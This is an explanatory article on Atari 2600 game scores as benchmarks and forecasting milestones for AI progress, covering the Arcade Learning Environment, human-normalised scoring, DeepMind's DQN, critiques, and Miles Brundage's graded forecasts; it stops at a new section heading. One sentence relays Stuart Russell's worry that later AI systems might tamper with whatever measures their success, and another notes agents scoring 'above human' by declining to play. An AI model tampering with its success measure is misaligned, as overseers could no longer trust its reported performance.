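# Superhuman Atari play as a forecasting milestone and a signal of AI progress

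## Atari benchmark scores and forecasting milestones explained

From 2015 to the mid-2020s, researchers and forecasters used scores on video games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, as evidence of how fast artificial intelligence was advancing and as a check on whether experts could predict its progress. Several forecasters gave dates or probabilities for when a program would outscore people at these games, and in 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, a program that beat a human reference score on 57 of them. The people who then judged whether the forecasts had come true disagreed, and the underlying question is whether such scores measure general capability or skilled work on one benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to compare systems.

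### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets a program play Atari 2600 games through an emulator, which imitates the old console on a modern computer. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built it to measure general competence, meaning an algorithm's ability to handle many tasks without being tailored to each one. They argued in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2013, first circulated in 2012) that testing on a handful of problems favours methods that fit those problems and hides the expert labour needed to move a method to a new one. Their tasks therefore had to be varied, resemble situations that might come up in practice, and come from somebody other than the experimenter. Commercial video games met these requirements. Companies produced more than 500 for the console, for people to enjoy rather than for machine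 learning research.

An agent, the program that plays, receives the game screen as an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It then chooses one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. ALE gives the agent the change in the player's score from frame to frame as its reward, and signals when a game has ended. The agent receives no rules and no indication of which moving shape it controls. Learning this way, by trial, error and reward, is called reinforcement learning.

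"General" here refers only to the learning procedure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the task as learning each game separately using a single algorithm with the same fixed settings. An agent that has mastered Pong has learned nothing about Breakout, so researchers train another copy from scratch for that game.

Bellemare and colleagues started from the 381 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. They kept those that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. This left 123, from which they drew 50 at random as test games. Five more (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) served as training games, on which researchers could adjust a method before trying it on the 50, ideally once and with no changes afterwards. Testing on separate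 games revealed a weakness in one of their own methods, which was designed to detect objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the five training games but much worse on the unseen ones.

Atari 57, the set that later became standard, differs slightly from the original 55 games. According to the full list in Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), *Atari-5*, it lacks four of them (Carnival, Elevator Action, Journey Escape and Pooyan) and adds six others (Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge). The two sets therefore share 51 games, not the 55 given in Grace (2020), *Atari early*, a post in which an organiser of a survey of AI researchers judged an Atari forecast. Only 46 of the 51 were drawn at random. The random draw is the main reason to think that success on the 57 would carry over to the hundreds of other Atari games, but it covers only about four-fifths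 of the set. The filter before the draw also matters, because games with their own Wikipedia pages were probably among the better known.

### The human-normalised score

Raw scores do not compare across games. A Pong score runs from −21 to 21, while a good player of Chopper Command collects thousands of points. Researchers therefore place each agent on a scale between two reference points, random play at 0% and a human player at 100%:

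human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Van Hasselt and colleagues report scores for the tank game Battle Zone of 3,560 points for random play, 33,030 for the human and 25,240 for the agent. The agent scored 21,680 points more than random play and the human 29,470 more, so the agent's normalized score is 21,680 / 29,470, or 73.6%.

The human scores in this formula originally came from a professional game tester. DeepMind collected them for its 2015 paper on the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that performed at a level comparable to the tester's across 49 games. According to the protocol Grace quotes, the tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, and the average became the reference score. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at normal speed, with the sound off and without pausing, saving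 or reloading.

The scale would have been very different with a different human player. For their paper, Bellemare and colleagues had a beginner who had never touched an Atari 2600 play a few games. The beginner averaged 156 points on Seaquest, while the human reference score that researchers now use for that game is 42,054.7. Bellemare and colleagues were also wary of human scores because people often play without trying to maximise points and bring knowledge of the world that an agent lacks.

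It is also not entirely clear where the current reference scores come from. Aitchison and colleagues took theirs from the Agent57 paper and note that they differ from the tester's 2015 scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the same numbers for its 26 games but credits them to the 2015 paper. The choice of reference scores noticeably changes the results. With the later scores for Battle Zone (2,360 and 37,187.5), the agent's 25,240 points would come to 66% instead of 73.6%.

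The formula also gives odd results where the gap between human and random play is small, or where the game limits what anyone can score. In van Hasselt and colleagues' figures for Double Dunk, a basketball game, the human scored −14.4 and random play −16.0. The gap is only 1.6 points, so an agent that lost by 6.4 scored 600%. A perfect game of Pong scores only 118%, because the human reference is already close to the maximum. An agent can also exceed human level without playing. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis and Double Dunk an agent that refused to take part avoided losing points and ended on zero, which on the current reference scores is 153% of human level in Tennis and 863% in Double Dunk.

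All this matters more when the scores for separate games are combined into one figure. The agent that scored 73.6% on Battle Zone and 600% on Double Dunk scored 0.98% on Asteroids. Its mean over the three is 225%, though it falls short of the human on two of them. The same thing happens on longer lists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) reports an agent's results on each game after 20 million frames of training. Over the first 17 games in its table, Alien to Defender, the mean is 434%, yet the agent is below 100% on 12 of them. Atlantis, at 5,719%, accounts for most of the mean, which drops to 104% without it.

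Many researchers prefer the median, the middle value once the scores are in order, which for those 17 games is 36%. But the median can hide large differences on individual games. *The Reactor* (2017) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare. An agent that scores nothing there and one that scores 2,500 points may have exactly the same median, because both scores are below human level. An agent can therefore have a high median and still fail completely on some games. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, has a median of 2,041% in Aitchison and colleagues' data, but Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, count it above the human reference on only 51 of the 57 games.

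Two other summary measures show more directly whether an agent plays every game well. One is the capped score, which counts anything above 100% of human level as 100%. The mean therefore reaches 100% only when every game does, but it doesn't show how far an agent exceeds human level. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) describes this score and its drawbacks. The other measure is the share of games in which an agent scores above a given level, which Bellemare and colleagues proposed and *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) still reports.

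### Frames, decisions and hours

Papers on Atari agents measure experience in frames, and the console produces 60 frames a second. Bellemare and colleagues let their agents act on every fifth frame. Later work settled on every fourth, with the chosen action held in between, which makes 15 decisions a second. Readers can use these two rates to convert any training budget into hours of play.

| Frames | Decisions (one per 4 frames) | Playing time | Where the figure occurs |
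|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 4,500 | 5 minutes | longest episode for the human tester |
| 108,000 | 27,000 | 30 minutes | longest test episode in many later papers |
| 400,000 | 100,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes | training allowance in the Atari 100k test |
| 200 million | 50 million | about 38.5 days | training per game in van Hasselt and colleagues |
| 100 billion | 25 billion | about 52.7 years | Agent57's training per game, as Fan reports it |

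Computers do not need that long, because the emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. Van Hasselt and colleagues completed their 38.5 days of play in about a week on one graphics processor. But playing time is a fairer basis for comparison with human learning, and the tester had two hours of practice.

Time limits during testing also change what a score means. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) followed the 2015 test procedure but let agents play for 30 minutes instead of five, a large advantage in games where points add up for as long as the player survives. The time limit can even change the skill a game calls for. Aitchison and colleagues give the example of Demon Attack, a shooting game in which an agent has to take risks to score quickly under a short limit but does better to concentrate on staying alive under a long one.

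### The parts of a forecasting milestone

In forecasting, a milestone is a described achievement to which people assign dates or probabilities, and resolving it means judging whether it has happened. A useful milestone needs an event, a success threshold, the conditions under which it must be met, a date, and a judge. Writers often leave one or two of these implicit, and the omission may go unnoticed for years, until a result meets the milestone under one reading but not another.

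The 2016 survey that Grace helped run includes a good example of a forecasting milestone: "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." The event is a program playing Atari games, the threshold is scoring higher than the testers on all of them, and the condition is using no game-specific knowledge. Respondents estimated when the task would become feasible, which in the survey meant that one of the best resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The wording does not specify who judges whether the milestone has been met.

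Whether a forecast about Atari came true can depend on how the threshold is defined. If a forecaster in 2018 had predicted an agent "above human level on Atari", the agent with the mean of 434% would have met the prediction by its mean score but not by its median. MuZero's median is about twenty times the human level, but it still fails a question about all the games. The word "all" is also ambiguous, because the standard test has 57 games and the console had more than 500. Grace had to guess what the respondents had taken the phrase to mean, and thought most of them had in mind either the 57 games or everything on the Atari 2600, rather than every game the company Atari ever released.

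A milestone's conditions can be just as ambiguous. The survey did not define game-specific knowledge. The term clearly covers a program with the map of a level written into it, but less extreme cases are unclear. For instance, ALE can give an agent the minimal set of actions that a particular game needs, so that it doesn't try buttons that do nothing. Bellemare and colleagues chose not to use this information in their experiments. If another team did use it, a strict judge could say that the agent had received knowledge about the game, while a lenient one could reply that any human player can read the same information in the manual.

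The survey question was about when a task becomes feasible, which is normally before anyone achieves it. When a laboratory announces a result, it shows that the task was feasible by then at the latest, and perhaps a year or more earlier. A judge may also call a task feasible before anyone has performed it, based on a similar achievement. Grace reasoned this way about the Atari games outside the 57, asking whether a well-resourced lab could master them within a year.

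Some forecasting questions name a person or organisation to decide the outcome, or specify the evidence that will settle it. The 2016 survey did neither, so anyone could take on the job. In 2020 Grace, one of the people who had asked the question, did so. She set out to establish whether the agent had outperformed professional testers, whether it had done so without game-specific knowledge, whether its success extended to all Atari games, and whether the result had any other problems. She could confirm a professional tester's involvement in only 49 of the 57 games. For the other eight, she inferred from the phrase "human baseline" that a similar standard applied.

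## The 2015 deep Q-network result as a sign of AI progress

In February 2015, *Nature* published the result that turned Atari scores into evidence about the pace of AI. DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, reported that DQN had learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score alone, and called the outcome "human-level control". *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had presented an earlier version. The researchers started from a program that had learned backgammon from its own games and beaten the best human players two decades before, and considered whether faster hardware and newer neural networks might take the same idea much further.

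### How DQN learned

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, which training changes little by little. DQN's network takes in recent screen images and outputs one number for each available action, estimating how many points the agent will collect after taking it. Later points count for less than sooner ones. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to try new things, and does this less often as training goes on.

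The estimates begin as guesswork. DQN improves each one by comparing it with a target that it can calculate one step later:

target = points just gained + γ × (highest estimate on the next screen)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later points. Suppose the network's estimate for a move is 5, the move earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimate of 6. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training raises the estimate slightly, from 5 towards 6.4. After millions of such corrections, the estimates for earlier moves also reflect the rewards they led to.

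This rule, Q-learning, dates from the late 1980s. Getting it to work with a large neural network took two more techniques, which Daley and Amato (2021) describe in detail in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*. The first is experience replay. DQN stores each step of play in a memory and trains on random draws from it, because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and training on them in order works poorly. Replay also lets the agent learn from the same moment several times. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's public account of the work, that performance deteriorated severely without replay. The second technique is a separate copy of the network that supplies the estimates for the target. DQN updates this copy only at intervals, so that the target doesn't shift with every correction.

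DeepMind impressed other researchers by using one network design and the same settings for all 49 games, which included side-scrolling shooters, boxing and car racing. Kumaran and Hassabis wrote that DQN worked "out of the box" and outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. DeepMind trained a separate copy of the network on 200 million frames of each game. Daley and Amato put the total at 9.8 billion frames, or about 5.2 years of continuous play.

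### What "human-level" meant

The main finding, according to Kumaran and Hassabis, was that DQN performed at more than 75% of a professional human player's level on more than half the games, measured on the human-normalised scale. DQN did not beat the professional on most games. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the report of the 2016 survey of AI researchers, puts the share of games on which DQN outscored professional testers at 47%, or 23 of 49.

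The 75% threshold gives a higher count. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, credit DQN with human-level play or better on 29 games, or 59%, which fits the 75% threshold but not the stricter one. In the six games that make up the difference, DQN lost to the tester by a modest margin. In Ice Hockey, for example, DQN's score was 79.33%, according to the tables in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a later DeepMind paper. Freeway, at 102.36%, counts under either threshold.

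The looser 75% threshold is defensible, since two competent players' scores might easily differ by a quarter. But some common descriptions of the result are true only at that threshold. Daley and Amato, for example, call DQN the first algorithm to reach human-level performance on a majority of the Atari 2600 games, which is true at 75% but not at 100%.

The scores also depended on how the test began. In DeepMind's original procedure the agent started from the opening of each game, after a short and random period of doing nothing. Researchers then introduced a second test, in which the agent takes over from positions that a human player has reached. Its purpose, as Lake and colleagues explain, was to stop a network from succeeding by memorising a long sequence of moves from a single starting point. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has DQN's scores on both tests,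 and these are the first seven games in alphabetical order:

| Game | DQN, usual start | DQN, human start |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 42.74% | 7.07% |
| Amidar | 43.93% | 7.95% |
| Assault | 246.16% | 685.15% |
| Asterix | 69.95% | −0.54% |
| Asteroids | 7.31% | −0.50% |
| Atlantis | 451.84% | 477.76% |
| Bank Heist | 57.69% | 24.82% |

Five of the seven scores fell, some drastically. On Asterix, DQN was not far below the 75% threshold in the original test, but when it started from human positions it averaged 124.5 points, less than the 164.5 for random play, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. Scores rose on Assault and Atlantis, perhaps partly because the second test allowed 30 minutes of play instead of five. None of the seven games crossed either threshold, so the count of "human-level" games may have been more robust than the individual scores, though seven games are too few to be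 confident of that.

### How the result entered accounts of AI progress

Public alarm about DeepMind came before the Nature paper. In November 2014 Elon Musk posted a comment on the website Edge and later removed it. The International Business Times article *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quoted the comment and reported that his spokespeople had confirmed it. Musk wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind "have no idea how fast" the field was moving, and he put the risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. He did not mention Atari or any other result, and he said he was not referring to narrow AI, so the comment is evidence of little more than DeepMind's reputation among insiders, although it is sometimes taken as a reaction to the Atari work.

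In January 2015 the psychology blog Mind Hacks, in *Pwned by a self learning AI*, called the 2013 paper a barely mentioned study that "may herald a quiet revolution in artificial intelligence". The blogger was struck that nobody had told the system anything about the games.

A month later, DeepMind's Kumaran and Hassabis presented DQN as the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could go from raw pixels to actions on a wide variety of challenging tasks. They hoped that similar technology would let people ask a Google app to plan a trip across Europe, and that it would help scientists make sense of large datasets in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. Both the claim and the hopes went further than the evidence, which was that one learning procedure had coped with 49 games.

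Press coverage differed on how worrying the result was. Kotaku Australia's *This New AI Plays Space Invaders* gave the 75% figure correctly but described it as comparable to a professional tester's level, under a headline suggesting that game testers might lose their jobs. One reader pointed out in the comments that playing a game well has nothing to do with checking whether it works properly. Player.One's *Google DeepMind Atari Demo Is Impressive But AI Doesn't Scare DARPA Roboticist* was calmer, telling readers that machines that had beaten people at Space Invaders were still a long way from crushing their skulls.

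Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* and was already warning about the long-term risks of AI, also cited the result. In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he used it to illustrate a shift from programs that people fill with knowledge to programs that learn. According to Amara's transcript, he described AI that is not limited to one domain, such as a system that can "learn to play any computer game on the Atari console". This overstates the evidence, since DeepMind had tested DQN on 49 games and it did badly on several of them. Bostrom immediately added that AI was still nowhere near a human being's ability to learn and plan across domains.

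Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made the most widely repeated remark about the Atari result: "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed" (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Quanta Magazine, 2015). In the same interview, he said DQN "just doesn't get it" in games that need plans many steps long. A person who sees a locked door thinks of unlocking it and then of fetching the key, whereas DQN had no way to represent "unlock the door" as a single action. Russell considered this ability one of two or three missing pieces, and said that if researchers solved all of them, it was not clear to him that any major obstacle to human-level AI would remain. He saw DQN as evidence of fast progress, but his argument depended as much on his view that few problems were left.

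He did not consider DQN itself dangerous. He said it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of raising the score, because it could act only within the game. He worried about later systems that could act in the world and might tamper with whatever measured their success.

Accounts of the result also misstated how long the network took to learn. Quanta Magazine wrote that it had learned to play better than humans "in a matter of hours", and an article in The Conversation repeated the phrase alongside Russell's remark about the baby, adding "superhuman level". DQN trained on more than 900 hours of play for each game. The phrase was also wrong about computing time, since van Hasselt and colleagues still needed about a week per game. Daley and Amato reduced this to nine hours in 2021. A reader in 2015 who took "hours" to mean hours of practice would have concluded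 that DQN learned about as fast as a person, although critics' main objection was that it learned slowly.

### The Frostbite critique

Lake and colleagues, cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard, made that objection in detail. They called DQN a significant advance, then examined Frostbite, a game where it did badly. The player builds an igloo against the clock by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Only white floes add a piece to the igloo, and each turns blue when the player lands on it. Water, geese and bears are fatal, and fish are worth extra points. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to get back to it before time runs out. A good player has to plan a series of steps as well as react to what is on the screen.

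The tester practised each game for two hours, while DQN had about 924 hours, or 462 times as much, and also used each frame about eight more times through replay. Even with this much training, DQN reached less than 10% of the tester's score on Frostbite, so critics are too generous when they sometimes say that it needs hundreds of hours to do what a person does in two.

Improved versions of DQN soon closed most of the gap in final scores. One that replayed its more informative experiences more often reached 83% of the tester's score, and another that also had a more efficient network design reached 96%. Lake and colleagues acknowledged this and turned to the speed of learning. The first version scored about 46% after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours and under 3.5% after two hours, which was as much practice as the tester had. Random play scores about 1.5%, so the agent had learned almost nothing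 in its first two hours.

Two of the paper's four authors then played Frostbite, after each had watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Tomer Ullman scored 3,520 points after roughly five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. Joshua Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. The tester's average was 4,335. This is a weak experiment because both players had a stake in the answer and their single sessions were compared with an average over 30. The margin over DQN is so wide that a more careful study would be very unlikely to reverse it, but it might well change the 15 to 20 minutes the two players took to match the tester.

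A reviewer of the paper objected that people and DQN were not doing the same task, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, dangers and goals, while DQN starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their own point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn as they do would need to acquire and use that kind of prior knowledge. The reply works for their purposes, but it limits what the comparison can show about progress in general. They said their article had little bearing on researchers who were not trying to imitate human thinking. Someone who only wants a program that plays well can accept every figure about Frostbite and still regard DQN as a large step, particularly as Frostbite was one of its weakest games.

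Their other complaint was that DQN was rigid. They proposed new goals for Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or touching each floe exactly once. A person could take up any of these immediately, but DQN would need retraining. They also claimed that changing the colour or appearance of objects would be "devastating" for a trained network, but they did not test this.

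*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of this kind on newer agents, and the results partly support them. Three sets of runs averaged 301, 278 and 290 points on ordinary Frostbite, but only 9, 11 and 4 after the researchers moved the floes. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, stopping every car cut the average from 31 or more to 7 in one set of runs and to zero in the other two. Painting all the cars black had a less consistent effect, lowering two of the Freeway averages by about a fifth and a third and leaving the last unchanged. The Frostbite results need some caution because the agents had not mastered even the ordinary game, where 301 points is only about 7% of the tester's score.

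### From the critique to the survey questions

The 2016 survey of AI researchers went out in May, weeks after Lake and colleagues first circulated their paper, and both of its Atari questions cite them alongside DeepMind. One question, about outperforming testers on all Atari games, gives Frostbite as an example of a game that needs planning and has "posed problems for deep Q-networks". The other is about outscoring human novices on half the games after 20 minutes of play. Its background note contrasts DQN's 47% with its "hundreds of hours of play", and cites Lake and colleagues for the second figure. The 20-minute limit matches the longest practice time in their informal experiment, but Grace and colleagues do not say they took it from there.

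The survey also cites the critique outside its Atari questions, in one about learning to recognise an object from a single picture and another about beating the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey that repeated both Atari questions, the note on Frostbite differs by one word, saying that such games had "initially" posed problems for deep Q-networks. The note about hundreds of hours of play is unchanged.

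## Miles Brundage's yearly forecasts of Atari scores

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) graded Atari forecasts that he had made by drawing a line through past scores and continuing it, a simpler method than the survey of researchers. Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy, drew his first lines in April 2016, days before the survey went out. He made forecasts for the end of 2016 and the end of 2017, and checked both sets afterwards.

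Brundage plotted, by date, the best median and mean human-normalised scores that any single algorithm had achieved. He extended each series with both a straight line and an exponential curve, and assumed that future scores would fall between the two. In May 2016 he posted the resulting range for the median on Twitter, calling it a "sidenote" and making it conditional on Atari progress being "fairly predictable". In January 2017 he extended the lines by another year and added confidence levels. Both times he read the ranges off the graph by eye, without error bars, and acknowledged this weakness.

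The 2017 list also included one forecast about Montezuma's Revenge, a hard game, and one about how quickly agents learn. The learning-speed forecast used A3C for comparison, a 2016 agent that learns from many copies of a game running at once.

| Made | Forecast, in his words | Confidence | Result he compared it with | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | a median "in the vicinity of 190-250%" by the end of 2016, under the "no-op condition" | none given | two DeepMind conference submissions, near the bottom and top of the range | "fairly accurate" |
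| January 2017 | "Best median Atari score between 300 and 500% at end of 2017" | 80% | Ape-X, 434% | true, with a caveat about computing power |
| January 2017 | "Best median Atari score between 400 and 500% at end of 2017" | 60% | Ape-X, 434% | true, same caveat |
| January 2017 | "Best mean Atari score between 1500% and 4000% at end of 2017" | 60% | means above 1,500% in a 2017 paper on noisy networks | true, same caveat |
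| January 2017 | "Superhuman Montezuma's Revenge AI", meaning a score above 120% | 70% | no agent that reliably passed 120% | false, with "mild ambiguity" |
| January 2017 | "More efficient Atari learning": "get A3C's score using 5% as much data as A3C" | 70% | Rainbow's learning curve | true, with some ambiguity |

### From trend line to verdict

Brundage based his 80% forecast on two trends he had drawn in April 2016, a straight line and an exponential curve. At the end of that year he added two new scores to his graph. One was near the line and the other near the curve. Because he was forecasting the best reported score, he counted only the higher one and concluded that the median might be growing exponentially. Extending both trends to the end of 2017 gave him a range of 300% to 500%. He put 80% probability on that range and 60% on 400% to 500%, which implies a 20% chance of a score between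 300% and 400% and a 20% chance of one outside the range.

For most of 2017 the forecast looked likely to fail. In October DeepMind researchers published Rainbow, an agent that combined several improvements to DQN, and its median score was 223%. Ape-X, described in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018), then reached 434%, inside both of his ranges. Brundage based his judgment on a version of the paper that was still under review for a conference. He also asked Marc Bellemare, lead author of the ALE paper, who independently agreed that Ape-X had the best results available.

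Ape-X learns much as its predecessors did, but from far more play. In the Atari experiments, 360 copies of the agent played at once, each making random moves at a different rate, and sent their experiences to a shared memory. A single learner then trained on the experiences where the network's predictions had been furthest off. Ape-X used 22.8 billion frames per game, or about 12 years of continuous play, which was 114 times Rainbow's 200 million. It still finished in five days, against ten for Rainbow, because it had 376 processor cores as well as a graphics processor. Horgan and colleagues also varied the number of copies from 8 to 256 on six games. Scores rose consistently with more copies, even though the learner made no more updates, so more varied experience was enough to improve the results.

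Bellemare therefore agreed only with a large caveat. He told Brundage that comparing Ape-X with earlier agents was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in the technology. If the agents had been compared at equal computing power, he would have answered no to the forecasts for the median and the mean. Brundage accepted the point but kept his verdicts, because his forecasts had not specified computing power.

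A rough version of his exercise, using scores that Horgan and colleagues list for agents trained on one graphics processor for 200 million frames, shows the effect of the training budget. DQN, from 2015, has a median of 79%, and the best such agent from a 2016 paper has 172%. Extending that trend to 2017 gives 265% if the 93-point gain repeats, or 374% if the score grows by the same factor again. Rainbow, with the same budget, fell short of both figures at 223%, while Ape-X, with a much larger budget, exceeded both. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, but these results suggest that progress at a fixed budget was slowing in 2017 and that the larger budget more than made up for it.

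### Where the verdicts needed interpretation

A forecast of a median score is easier to judge than a forecast that an agent will be "superhuman". The median is a single number that researchers usually publish, and anyone with the scores for each game can recalculate it. To judge whether an agent is "superhuman", someone must decide which human to compare it with, how large the margin must be and which of its attempts count.

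For Montezuma's Revenge, Brundage specified in advance that the human was the professional game tester and that the bar for "superhuman" was 120%, but he forgot to say whether a single training run was enough. After making the forecast, he noticed that a 2016 paper by Bellemare had already reported one run well past 120%, though other runs with different random seeds and settings did not repeat it. If that run counted, the forecast had come true before he made it. Researchers usually report an average over several runs, so he marked the forecast false.

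The same 120% threshold worked better for Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional tasks from DeepMind. Brundage's forecast required both the mean and the median score to pass it. He calculated that the best agent of 2017 reached a mean of 165% and a median of 133.5% on the 13 tasks in use when he made the forecast, so he judged it correct.

Medians also depend on how researchers run the test. Brundage's 2016 forecast used the "no-op condition", the usual start, which includes a short random pause. In Horgan and colleagues' comparison, every agent with figures for both starts has a lower median with the human start. Ape-X drops from 434% to 358% and Rainbow from 223% to 153%. The median also depends on the choice of games. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) gives DQN a median of 48% over 49 games, whereas Horgan and colleagues give it 79% or 68% over 57, depending on the start. In his 2018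 review, Brundage defines his forecasts as covering "~49-57 Atari games", which leaves the exact set open.

These details cast doubt on his January 2017 verdict that his forecast of 190–250% for 2016 was fairly accurate. A year later he put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% for an agent whose developers had adjusted its settings for each game. By then he was counting only agents that used the same settings for every game. The adjusted agent was probably UNREAL, a DeepMind system that he excluded from the 2017 comparison for this reason. Horgan and colleagues list UNREAL at 250% when games start from positions taken from human play, but 331% from the usual start, the condition he had specified. On these figures the forecast was too low if UNREAL counts and too high if it doesn't, although Brundage may not have seen the 331% when he wrote his first review.

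UNREAL's score was probably also the higher of the two data points that convinced Brundage the median was growing exponentially. If so, he based his 2017 forecast partly on an agent that his later rule would have excluded.

His forecast for the mean had a different weakness, its wide range. It ran from 1,500% to 4,000%, or 1.7 to 4.6 times the best mean at the end of 2016, 877.23%. As evidence that the mean had passed 1,500%, he cited *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017), which added adjustable random noise to a network's settings to make it explore more systematically. He noted that the high means came from 300 million frames per game instead of the usual 100 or 200 million. Several other teams had not published a mean, and he could only guess that theirs were high. Outlier games such as Atlantis can also inflate a mean, so this forecast is the least informative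 about general progress.

### Learning speed and a missing frame count

The forecast about efficient learning was the hardest to judge. Brundage believed that UNREAL learned about ten times faster than A3C, and predicted that by the end of 2017 some agent would learn twice as fast as UNREAL, matching A3C's final score with a twentieth of the training data. Researchers seldom published an agent's score at each stage of training, so he and Bellemare had to estimate from a graph of Rainbow's progress.

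Brundage looked at the graph at 10 million frames, 5% of Rainbow's 200 million, and saw that Rainbow had already passed A3C's final score. But the forecast referred to 5% of A3C's data, and nobody had published how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames and thought Rainbow had needed about 7% or 8% of that, which would have made the forecast narrowly false. He then compared A3C's scores with UNREAL's learning curve and estimated that A3C had used about 1 billion frames, which made the forecast true.

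The second estimate is plausible. A3C trained for four days on 16 processor cores, which comes to just under 1 billion frames at the 180 frames a second per core that Bellemare's figure implies. The 5% allowance would then be about 50 million frames, and Rainbow would have met it comfortably on either man's reading of the graph. If A3C used 320 million frames, the allowance would be only 16 million, and Rainbow would have met it on one reading but not the other.

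A3C's developers also did not publish scores for the usual start, according to *Rainbow* (2017), so a full comparison under that condition was impossible. *Rainbow* takes each agent's scores from the point in training where the agent did best. Brundage refused to count the best single run on Montezuma's Revenge, but the published scores he relied on elsewhere may also be somewhat inflated by luck.

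### What the hits and misses show about trend extension

Brundage graded all his 2017 forecasts, on Atari and other subjects, with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast at 80% that comes true scores 0.04, and one at 70% that fails scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

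He calculated 0.22, slightly better than that. His sum includes a minor forecast about transfer learning that he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. The five Atari forecasts average 0.19 and the other six 0.23. Bellemare thought the three forecasts of median and mean scores should count as false at equal computing power. That would raise the Atari average to 0.39, far worse than forecasting 50% every time.

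Brundage concluded that his forecasts based on measured trends had done better than those that relied on a few optimistic experts or on his sense of which topics were fashionable. He partly blamed such experts for his wrong forecast about Montezuma's Revenge. An earlier failure fits this pattern too. In January 2015 he guessed that by 2016 DeepMind would be dominating hard games from around the year 2000. He later called this guess misguided because the company was still publishing results on Atari.

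The record supports his conclusion only weakly. He based three of the 2017 forecasts on extending a measured trend, and the results in one paper, on Ape-X, determined the outcome of two of them. All his misses were too optimistic, although he pointed out that some forecasts, such as the one on Montezuma's Revenge, had no upper limit and so could not have been too pessimistic.

A trend line through the best published Atari scores combines the effects of better methods and larger budgets, so it can continue when one slows down and the other speeds up. It can help predict what score a well-funded laboratory will reach, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how fast learning algorithms are improving, because it does not show how much was spent on each gain. Brundage saw this problem in 2017, when he suggested asking how much AI progress researchers were getting for a given amount of input,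 but his forecasts did not separate better methods from larger budgets.

A trend in median scores also doesn't help predict progress on the hardest games. Ape-X nearly doubled the best earlier median from an agent that used the same settings for every game, but Brundage still considered Montezuma's Revenge unsolved. Progress on that game depended on whether an agent could find rewards at all, and extrapolating from scores on other games could not predict when that would happen.

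Brundage also expected the trend to flatten eventually, because each test game has a time limit that caps the score, but he did not calculate at what level. He ended the 2018 review with "To be continued", with 70% confidence, but it was still the newest post on his blog in June 2026.

Another attempt to keep such records also lapsed. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, ran the AI Progress Measurement project, which Eckersley and Nasser (2017) describe in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*. They gathered results on games, vision, language and other tasks into one public document, with code that extracted Atari scores from tables in research papers, and drew on a collection by Brundage and Jack Clark. Their Atari data kept the two starting conditions separate, and they concluded that agents played most but not all of the games better than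 people. They also listed transfer between arcade games as a problem to track, but had not yet defined a way to measure it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites the project as an example of quantitative work on AI forecasting, but it has not been updated since 2017, according to a notice on the EFF's archived page.

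## The Atari questions put to AI researchers in 2016 and 2019

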